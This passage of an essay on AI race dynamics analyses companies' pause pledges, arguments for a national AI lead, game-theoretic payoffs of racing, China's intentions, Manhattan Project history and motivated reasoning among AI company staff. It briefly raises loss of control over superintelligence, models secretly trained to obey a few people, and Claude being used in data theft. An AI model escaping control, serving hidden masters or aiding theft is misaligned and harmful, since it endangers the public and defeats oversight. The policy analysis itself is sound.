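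OpenAI's two-week pause is limited evidence of what the company would do if it had more to lose, since two weeks would set a developer back little compared with the lead it might lose by stopping for a year. OpenAI also decided for itself when the new safeguards were good enough to resume. Fortune (2026) later reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher had reached a record in mid-August, around the time the company announced the pause. The two facts are compatible because the pause covered only some of OpenAI's work, but research there had clearly not stopped.

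### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other leading developers have also published conditions, some more binding than others. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 said that if a model passed a warning threshold and the available safeguards weren't enough, the company's response might include holding back its release or further development, which left the company free to do neither. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 was firmer, and said Meta would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk level until it could bring the risk down. But a model reached that level only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, so Meta's model could fall short of "critical" just because a rival had a similar one.

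xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a risk framework in August 2025 with unusually precise numbers. For example, it aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 harmful requests of certain kinds. Anyone with the same set of requests could check this. It is mostly a standard for releasing models, however, and on stopping, xAI said only that it might temporarily shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

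All three companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, also accepted a stricter rule at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. None of them made this commitment depend on what its competitors did. This commitment is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's new scaling policy, or with any argument that a careful company must keep going because the others will.

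## When the leader is a country or a single joint project

Companies usually say they can't stop alone because other companies would carry on. When someone proposes that every American company stop together, the usual objection is that China would carry on. The safe-leader argument then becomes an argument about countries: a rival state will build superintelligence if it can, the first state to have it may be able to dominate the others, and so the more trustworthy state must build it first.

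The difference between companies and countries matters most to the premise that somebody will build advanced AI anyway. A law could make every American company stop, but no authority can make both the United States and China stop, so restraint between them depends largely on what each government believes about the other.

### The case for a national lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares superintelligence to the technology that won the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because automated scientists would do decades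 of military research in that time. Such a lead might even let a country find a rival's quietest submarines and destroy its nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

He also argues that a lead makes AI safer. During an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, developers might need to stop for six months to check that they can still control their models. A country could do this without losing its lead if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. He calls this the ability to "cash in" parts of the lead. He thinks a treaty is a fanciful alternative, since a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain by cheating. He wants an alliance of democracies to get well ahead and then enforce safety rules on everyone else.

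Amodei proposed a gentler version in June 2026. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines, and called on democracies to form a coalition. Its members would share advanced chips, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards. He wrote that "ideally, the entire world would eventually join".

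That goal distinguishes Amodei's plan from a plan for permanent domination, but Chinese leaders would have trouble telling the two apart. In its early years, the coalition would withhold chips from China and build AI-powered weapons whether or not it meant to let China in later. To join, China would probably have to give up some of the surveillance and censorship its government relies on.

A different difficulty with Aschenbrenner's plan is that a country can't use the same months of its lead for both safety and military dominance. Suppose it is twelve months ahead and believes that it needs nine of them to be militarily dominant. That leaves three months for safety, and the more valuable it thinks a lead is, the less willing it will be to spend even those. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that Aschenbrenner assumed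 the United States would want to use its lead for safety. They point out that the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions made by people who want to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They think a state that raced would then have to overcome three dangers, each of which follows from its own reasons for racing.

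The earliest danger is war. If the United States were about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China's leaders would have good reason to stop it, perhaps by attacking data centres and chip factories and hoping the fighting would stay limited. The United States could avoid this risk only if China didn't understand what superintelligence means, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race. In the first case, China wouldn't be racing, so the Americans would have no need to hurry. In the second, the project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres. In the third, the race would be so close that the Americans would have no lead to use for safety work. Spying makes matters worse, because the American lead would vanish if China could steal the models, and China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

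If the United States finished the project anyway, it would own a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces, and losing control of it would threaten the United States as much as anyone. Loss of control would also be more likely than under slower progress. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. But safety methods are most likely to fail during a sudden jump, when researchers have the least time to replace them. Katzke and Futerman say that the racers' own assumption makes loss of control more likely, but they don't say how likely it is.

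Even if a state kept control of its advanced AI, a few people would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the state had over foreign armies. A country that raced to build AI in order to protect democracy from dictatorship could therefore become a dictatorship itself.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so, and would race only if it expects the other to race. With their numbers, the payoffs to a state are:

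| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round, which would make it best to hold back whatever the rival did. The version here follows their text.)

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive with quite imperfect inspections.

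That threshold depends heavily on how much worse it is to lose a race than to be in one. If a state that held back while its rival raced got −20 instead of 0, it would need to be about 72% sure that its rival would hold back too. People who fear Chinese domination have a number like this in mind. But if a race between the two would also be disastrous, worth −15 to each instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 38%. People who say only that losing would be terrible leave out how bad the race itself would be.

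### Replies from supporters of a lead

A supporter can reply that China is unlikely to start a war over data centres. Rendall and his co-authors oppose racing but share some of this doubt. They find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop a seemingly harmless activity, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think the risk would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, or if the competition worsened the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

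This reply creates a problem for the supporter, because if Chinese leaders think superintelligence is science fiction, they aren't racing to build it. Aschenbrenner answers that they haven't "woken up" yet but will. That is coherent, but it makes his strategy depend on timing. The United States would have to get far ahead before Chinese leaders took superintelligence seriously, without its own effort convincing them to.

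Another reply is that AI could give a large but not decisive advantage. The United States would then have reason to want a lead, and China would have less reason to risk a war to prevent it. I think this is the supporters' best answer to Katzke and Futerman, whose trap depends on an overwhelming advantage. But supporters who give this answer can no longer claim that the free world's survival depends on winning, so they lose much of their justification for taking extra risks to win.

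Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner would dominate. They suggest that an AI system might overwhelm a rival fifteen capability levels behind it but not a rival one level behind. Large leads would be hard to keep, because AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, and competitors can train a model to imitate a better one. An intelligence explosion might open a larger gap, but it would also make it less likely that anyone stayed in control.

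Their payoffs support this conclusion less than they suggest. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not dominate. They say this means racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But if its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. On these numbers, a state with any doubt about its rival should still race.

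Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument works only if a state's choice affects its rival's, which they believe it does. Suppose the rival would hold back with probability 0.8 if the state held back, but only 0.2 if the state raced. Holding back is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If the rival were certain to race whatever the state did, holding back would lose this advantage. They take no position on what a state should do in that case, because they think no rival is certain to race.

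A supporter can answer that restraint might not influence Beijing, and that denying China chips is safer than trusting it. Chip controls can extend a lead without making American models arrive sooner, which is an advantage over racing harder. But they may also lead China to make its own chips and to treat AI as a military contest.

Rendall and colleagues point out that a safety-minded country could share safety methods with its rivals even if it didn't win the AI race. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent this. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing AI safety methods would be a kind of race to the top between states, though it would be harder when a method also made models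 more useful.

### One Western project

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In the rough research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought examined the more general question of whether Western developers should merge their efforts.

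A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that regulation might also reduce it, and that competitors have reasons to expose each other's mistakes and to look safer than each other. The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could speed up the project and give it a longer lead, so it could slow down later without falling behind. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a large government project might be slow. Politicians who had created the project to beat China would also find it awkward to let it pause.

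A merger could also improve or weaken security. There would be fewer systems to protect, and the government could give a single project its best defences. But a spy who got in would find everything in one place, so rivals would try harder to get in, and perhaps earlier. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would protect models better from terrorists and weak states than from China, which has the means and the motive to keep trying.

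Critics of a single project worry most that it would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the skill to notice if someone had secretly trained its models to obey a few people. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and it would be closer to the government than any one of several companies would be. Its designers could build in checks and balances, but its leaders could later ignore them, whereas a company that stops serving its customers loses them to a competitor.

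Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but guess that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. Their guess depends partly on their view that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who put the risk at 40% and thought a merger would greatly reduce racing could reasonably disagree. Hadshar and Davidson care more about how a project is run than about how many there are. They suggest, for example, a central project that only trains and tests models, then gives several companies access to adapt and sell them.

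Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more favourable to a joint project if the United States shares it with allies and companies. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which several allies shared the costs and a private contractor led the work. Compared with private companies and a purely national project, he ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding an adversarial race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. He ranks it second to the national project for security and last for feasibility.

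These rankings are Belfield's judgements, but he gives a plausible reason for several of them. An American president would have trouble planning a surprise attack with a system that allies helped to run, so China might fear that system less. The project would also have to share risk assessments among its members, and could show edited versions to China. He rules out Chinese membership as neither feasible nor desirable.

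The allies' influence would come mainly from their ability to leave. At the start this would be a serious threat, because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes the chips. But Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions. In the later stages he describes, the partnership absorbs the remaining private and national projects and may become the only buyer of the best chips. Leaving would then be hardest when the allies most needed that option. Britain had a similar experience with the Manhattan Project. It handed over research and scientists, but the Americans kept it out of decisions and denied it access to the bomb after the war.

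### Is China racing?

All of these plans depend on what China intends. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* argues that China's strategy puts long-term development ahead of superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (spring 2026) gives much of the evidence. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state has made no concerted move to centralize computing power. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

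The published plans are weak evidence, because a government racing secretly might leave AGI out of them. Scattered computing power is better evidence, because a serious state project would need a great deal of it in one place, where foreign governments could probably see it being built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also noted in 2025 that talent still moved between countries and many leading models were free to download, neither of which they would expect in a real race.

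Some of the evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the US–China race largely a fiction and places the real race among American companies, but it also cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. In October 2026, a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, so Chinese developers can be close behind without a national crash programme.

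The sceptics are also less independent of one another than they might seem. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, and two of the three papers against racing cite him. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote both of those papers, one of them with Rendall. Still, several China specialists quoted by Transformer agree with them, and I think the evidence makes it more likely than not that Beijing was not racing to superintelligence by mid-2026. We can infer much less from it about what Beijing would do if it came to believe that the United States was about to win such a race.

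American claims about Chinese plans have a poor record too. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

### How believing in a race can create one

A July 2024 forum post, *Against Aschenbrenner*, argues that Aschenbrenner's essay helps to bring about the dangerous world it describes. American leaders who announce that they mean to dominate the world with AI could give China more reason to fear them, and Americans who think that China will never hold back may stop looking for agreements. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. Such talk can also weaken cautious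 people in China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that Washington's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

That is one person's account, and nobody has measured how much American talk affects Chinese policy. Aschenbrenner expects soaring revenues and automated programming to get the Chinese government's attention, and Chinese officials would see both whatever Americans said. If China starts to race, people who predicted this will say they were right. To justify that claim, they would need evidence that China would have raced even if the United States had behaved differently, such as a decision made before the American escalation or plans that did not mention it.

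An example from Katzke and Futerman shows why beliefs about the rival matter so much. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will. If they think both outcomes are equally bad, they will build it. But if inspections or better intelligence lowered the 20% to 5%, they should hold back. They should also count the other dangers of racing. An independent 6% risk of war and a 6% risk of a seizure of power at home would raise the total risk of building from 10% to about 20.5%. That is more than the 20% risk of holding back, even if their estimate of what China will do hasn't changed.

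A supporter of racing should therefore be able to say what would lower their estimate. For example, it might fall if Chinese companies continued to publish their best models, or if Beijing agreed to let foreigners monitor its largest data centres. Opponents should expect to change their minds if Beijing gathered its best chips into one secret project, stopped its companies from releasing models or kept its researchers from publishing.

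Aschenbrenner admitted that he did not know the Chinese government's intentions, but wanted the United States to assume that it would face an all-out Chinese effort. This can be a sensible precaution. It becomes self-sealing if signs of a Chinese effort are taken as proof that the race is on, while a lack of signs is taken only to mean that China hasn't yet recognized the importance of advanced AI. That would repeat Team B's mistake about the Soviet navy. A critic can make the same mistake in reverse by treating every cautious Chinese statement as sincere and every ambitious one as a reaction to American threats.

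### The atomic bomb

The history of the atomic bomb shows what can happen when evidence about a rival arrives. The American project began because scientists feared a German bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942, as the US Army was taking over the American project, the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research, though the Allies didn't know this.

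To find out, the United States sent a team of soldiers and scientists, the Alsos mission, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In Strasbourg in late November 1944, the team found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German physicist. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted more proof. The mission continued until the spring of 1945, when it found the last German experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

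Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. In an essay published in 1985, he wrote that he had worked on the bomb only so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using one. He recalled being shocked when Groves remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that the Germans had apparently given up. Rotblat asked to leave, and left on Christmas Eve. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. People often describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience, though much of the story comes from his own memory four decades later.

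Most others stayed, many of them because the Alsos findings were secret and most of the project's workers didn't even know they were building a bomb. Rotblat thought the scientists who had qualms stayed most often out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers if they left. He believed most of his colleagues had no such qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later testified that the laboratory never worked harder than after Germany surrendered.

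Japan was a real reason to continue, and people may reasonably continue a project for a new purpose. But the project had no rule that it would stop if Germany wasn't building a bomb, so even conclusive evidence that Germany had none had little effect. Secrecy made this worse. Belfield notes that the government hid the project's funding from Congress, the Cabinet and the vice president, and that the public never debated whether to build or use the bomb.

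The Manhattan Project also helped start a different race, with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies, including Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, supplied much of the design. Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

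That history weakens Aschenbrenner's case, because he cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as proof that a leader can enforce safety rules on the world. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years, but its 1946 plan for international control failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970, by which time five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The treaty then helped limit their spread, so he is right that powerful states can sometimes impose rules on others. But the United States secured the treaty together with the Soviet Union, long after losing its monopoly.

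The analogy between AI and the bomb fails in several ways. A bomb can't decide to act on its own. Before the first test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated the risk and found it negligible. Nobody can yet do such a calculation for superintelligence. Germany was losing the war, so evidence that it had no bomb in 1944 was close to proof that it never would, but China could still start a serious effort next year. On the other hand, outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies release, whereas the Allies had to wait until they captured von Weizsäcker's papers.

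The bomb also had only one customer, the US government. If Germany had been the only reason to build it, the government could have closed the project and few people would have lost money. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be competing for customers and investors even if the United States learned that China had no interest in superintelligence.

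## Self-interest, selection and the limits of suspicion

Many people who run or work for AI companies now own very valuable shares. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). At that valuation, someone who owns 0.01% of the company has $150 million at stake.

Some people with a lot to gain may be lying about safety, but critics often conclude that they all must be. People can also come to sincerely believe claims that benefit them, and this applies to the critics too.

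### How wishes shape honest judgements

In motivated reasoning, what someone wants to conclude shapes how they reason, often without their noticing. In the standard account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people's wishes influence which memories they search, which standards of proof they apply and how hard they look for flaws. She argued that people still can't believe whatever they like, because they want to see themselves as objective and need a justification that might convince a neutral observer. In one of her experiments, students read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, but coffee drinking made no difference among men.

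Motivated reasoners believe what they say, whereas liars don't and may judge the evidence well in private. Private emails can therefore expose a lie, but they will rarely expose motivated reasoning, because a motivated reasoner says the same thing to friends as to the public.

Motivated reasoning also differs from self-sealing reasoning. If Kunda is right, strong enough evidence will change a motivated reasoner's mind, because they can no longer find a reasonable-sounding excuse for rejecting it. And a person with nothing to gain can reason in a self-sealing way out of habit or loyalty.

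Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed how easily this kind of bias arises in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave students the papers from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from the driver who had hit him. Each student played either the motorcyclist or the driver, and each pair bargained over a settlement for small sums of real money. If they couldn't agree, a judge's decision determined the award and both sides paid legal costs. Before bargaining, the students privately guessed what the judge had awarded, and earned a bonus if they came close.

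When students knew their roles before reading the papers, those playing the motorcyclist guessed $18,555 more on average than those playing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When students learned their roles only after reading, the gap fell to $6,936 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. In an earlier version of the experiment, the two sides also disagreed by an average of $17,709 about what settlement would be fair. Lying probably doesn't explain the gap, because a student who privately guessed too high only reduced their own chance of a bonus.

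Most of the bias therefore seems to arise while people are reading the evidence, rather than when they sum it up. This is a problem for people who already run AI companies, because they learned their role long ago and read each new accident or test result with it in mind. Carlsmith is in a better position than most. When he joined Anthropic, he wrote that he felt lucky to have formed and published many of his core views about AI before working for an AI company. His role could still bias how he reads anything he has learned since, though it could not have affected his earlier reading of the older evidence.

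Professionals show the same bias. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore described a study in which 139 working auditors judged the accounts in five deliberately ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company they were auditing had hired them, and the others imagined working for a different company that did business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. They had no real client and no fee, so an imaginary employer was enough to shift their judgement. Because the cases were ambiguous, the study doesn't suggest that auditors would approve an obvious fraud.

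### Shares, salaries and colleagues

People who judge safety at AI companies also work with ambiguous evidence, and their employers pay them partly in shares. After Carlsmith announced his move in 2025, a reader asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares. The reader thought that someone with his job should, as a basic precaution, not stand to lose a fortune by deciding that further training was unsafe.

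Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He said that shares might bias his judgement of the risks and that, even if they didn't, they might give him a reason to put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's. He thought this was most true of the company's leaders, who have the most shares and influence. But he didn't want to turn the money down casually. He mentioned the good that donations could do and his own freedom, security and family, and acknowledged that some of these reasons weren't altruistic. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and give them up later if he concluded that he should.

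An Anthropic employee in the same discussion was less worried because they had often argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and hadn't noticed the shares having any effect. Another reader replied that failing to notice an influence is poor evidence that it isn't there. The employee conceded that outsiders could reasonably think so, but said other pressures were much stronger. These included like-minded colleagues, a secure and prestigious job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of being an insider.

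That is plausible but not very reassuring. An employee whose friends all believe in the company could lose those friendships, as well as money, by doubting it, and selling their shares would remove only the financial pressure. One commenter concluded that staff should refuse shares and also have a plan for resisting their colleagues' influence.

Another participant gave an argument for keeping shares. An employee who calls for a costly delay may persuade colleagues more easily if they know the delay will cost that employee money too. The argument is weaker outside the company, where many people think predictions of extinction are good for business.

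Some employees plan to give much of their money away, and one had made a binding pledge to donate half of their shares. Such a pledge reduces what the donor stands to gain. But the donor still wants the shares to rise, and now has an unselfish reason to, which might make the bias harder to notice. Any charity that expects such a gift also has an interest in the share price.

The reader who first questioned Carlsmith also pointed out that it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival depends on a particular decision, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. The auditors' study supports this, and it's a good reason to worry about conflicts of interest without accusing anyone of bad faith.

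### How unbiased groups can still go wrong

Groups can make a serious mistake together even if none of them is biased. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called one way this happens "the unilateralist's curse". It arises when each of several groups can take an action alone and will do so if it estimates that the action's value is positive, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone.

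Suppose that starting another AI company is truly worth −1, in some unit of benefit to the world. Several groups each estimate this value independently. Their estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall between −2 and 0. Each group has about a 16% chance of getting a positive estimate. The chance that at least one of n groups gets one is

1 − 0.84ⁿ,

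which gives these results:

| Groups that could enter | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

A group that enters will be sincere. On average, its estimate will be about +0.5, although the true value is −1. Outsiders who look for greed or dishonesty to explain its decision won't find any.

If self-interest adds a small bias, raising every group's estimate by half a unit, the chance that at least one of the five enters rises from 58% to 84%. Better information lowers that chance. Without bias, it would be about 11% if the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1.

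The model doesn't show that founding an AI company is a mistake. If founding one were worth +1, at least one of the five groups would almost certainly enter, and would be right to. But some thoughtful people's decision to enter is only weak evidence that they were right, since at least one group would probably have entered either way. The model also assumes that the groups make their estimates independently, which the founders of AI companies did not. Many of them knew one another, and the founders of Anthropic had worked at OpenAI. If the groups' errors were perfectly correlated, the chance that any of the five entered would fall back to 16%, but if one entered, all of them would.

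The unilateralist's curse can also prevent restraint. Suppose an agreement to slow AI development would be worth +1 but needs the consent of five companies, each of which makes the same kind of noisy estimate of its value. The chance that at least one wrongly refuses is also 58%.

Selection continues after a company opens. People who think the company does harm mostly don't apply, and some employees who change their minds leave, as the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, when he called publicly for a pause. Staff could therefore agree that their company does good even if most researchers in the field think it doesn't, so their agreement is weak evidence that it does.

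### What a motive can show

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, calls rejecting what someone says because they are biased "debunking". A debunker starts from the premise that a person is biased about some claim and concludes that their word on it deserves less confidence. Ballantyne thinks most of the difficulty lies in finding a good reason to accept the premise.

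Someone who is sure they are right may be tempted to conclude that a clever, well-informed person who disagrees must be biased. Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss anyone else, including people who know much more. A critic reasons this way if they are sure that Anthropic does harm and infer from this alone that its staff have deceived themselves.

Ballantyne prefers a method that starts from a known source of bias. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Christensen, you hear two teenagers, Kirsten and Aksel, in a music contest and think Kirsten played much better. The man beside you disagrees, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can give his opinion less weight without relying on your own view of the performance. But Ballantyne adds that if the father is also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism, you may no longer have good reason to think him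 biased. A debunker has to consider both the source of a bias and anything that might counteract it.

Employees' shares in Anthropic are clearly a source of bias. Their inside knowledge doesn't necessarily counteract it, since the students in Babcock's experiment all read the same papers and still disagreed. A record of arguing for costly decisions might count in their favor, if outsiders could see it. Ballantyne concludes that people will be able to debunk their opponents less often than they would like. People are also poor judges of their own bias. In 2002 the psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues found that people rate themselves as less prone to common biases than the average person.

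Even a successful debunking only weakens a person's word as evidence. Suppose a company would call its new model safe with probability 0.95 if it were safe and 0.70 if it weren't, because its staff want to release it. For an independent tester, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.20. A listener who starts out 50% confident that the model is safe should become about 58% confident if the company calls it safe, and about 82% confident if the tester does. An interested party's admissions are much stronger evidence than its assurances. If the company declined to call the model safe, the listener's confidence should fall from 50% to about 14%, close to the 11% that would follow if the tester declined.

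A motive also has no bearing on the parts of an argument that other people can check. The break-even formula for entering the race is correct or incorrect no matter who wrote it. A company's motives become relevant when it supplies the numbers, such as its own estimate of how much safer it is than its rivals.

### Suspicion that nothing can change

Amodei has complained that people can portray any decision as a scheme. He is right, and this should worry critics who attribute every safety measure to marketing, because no single decision is evidence for an explanation that would fit any decision.

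One accusation of this kind came in December 2026, after Amodei published a post about his part in writing AI laws. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), he said Anthropic had pushed for laws stricter than California's SB 53 in several other states. He also admitted that he had never read the company's leaked federal bill. A user, Alexey Fateev, replied that everything Amodei did was meant to win Anthropic more power and influence, and control over who may develop AI.

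Fateev's accusation covers both the strict state bills and the weak federal one. It could still be testable, because a company that wanted power might support strict rules where they hurt its competitors and weak ones where they would bind the company itself. The details of each bill should then fit that pattern, and someone who believed the accusation should become less confident if they don't. But "everything he does" treats any bill he supports as confirmation, whatever its details. Still, a single angry post is limited evidence of how anyone thinks.

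Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, made a charge that sounds similar but need not be self-sealing. When Anthropic weakened its scaling policy in February 2026, she said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. If the old policy was marketing and its removal revealed the truth, both seem to count against the company. But Khlaaf also thought Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms, such as fraud and the theft of Mexican government data with Claude's help. The company could answer that criticism, for example by greatly reducing such misuse.

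Mowshowitz's mixed verdict on Anthropic is easier to recognise as open to evidence, because a reader can tell which events raised or lowered his opinion of the company. He credits it with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but finds other things it does "deeply disappointing".

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and several Fields medallists, as well as people who want to pause AI and people who want to speed it up. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

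The statement combines charges that anyone can investigate with claims about what the company's leaders want:

| Charge | What outsiders can check | What they can't easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but races to build it first | Its warnings, its pace and what it tells investors | Whether it would slow down if its rivals did |
| It uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public | How it presents itself | Whether its leaders believe it |
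| It has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" | The old and new policies, and how it announced the change | Whether its stated reasons were the real ones |
| It has lobbied for "self-serving regulation" | Its letters, draft bills and spending | Whether it wanted the rules for its own benefit |
| It is making a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good" | Who controls the company, and how much computing power it has | What its leaders want the power for |

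The charge about self-improving AI is the best supported. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, two of whose founders signed the statement, cites a report by the evaluator METR as evidence that using AI in research had nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's AI development. It also quotes the company's share-sale filing, according to which Anthropic may "imminently" reach its own policy's threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. In September, Amodei had written that AI's self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". A company can pursue both care and speed, but they conflict, and Anthropic should be able to say what it gave up for the sake of care. It can cite its delayed training run and its 14-day wait, which outsiders can weigh against the speed-up.

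The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, also accuses Anthropic's leaders of being two-faced, warning about self-improvement in public while racing towards it in private. The institute's evidence of private racing is a leaked 2023 presentation that offered investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". Most of its other evidence comes from documents Anthropic published itself. The conflict between warning and racing is real, but by 2026 the company was doing little to hide it.

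"Quietly" is also doubtful, since Anthropic announced the most important change, to its scaling policy, openly. The word may fit other changes better.

The charge that Anthropic is amassing power is the hardest to test, because the company's growth fits either a good motive or a bad one. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warning of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". His warning describes motivated reasoning rather than a plot, and it fits the psychological evidence better than the statement's wording does.

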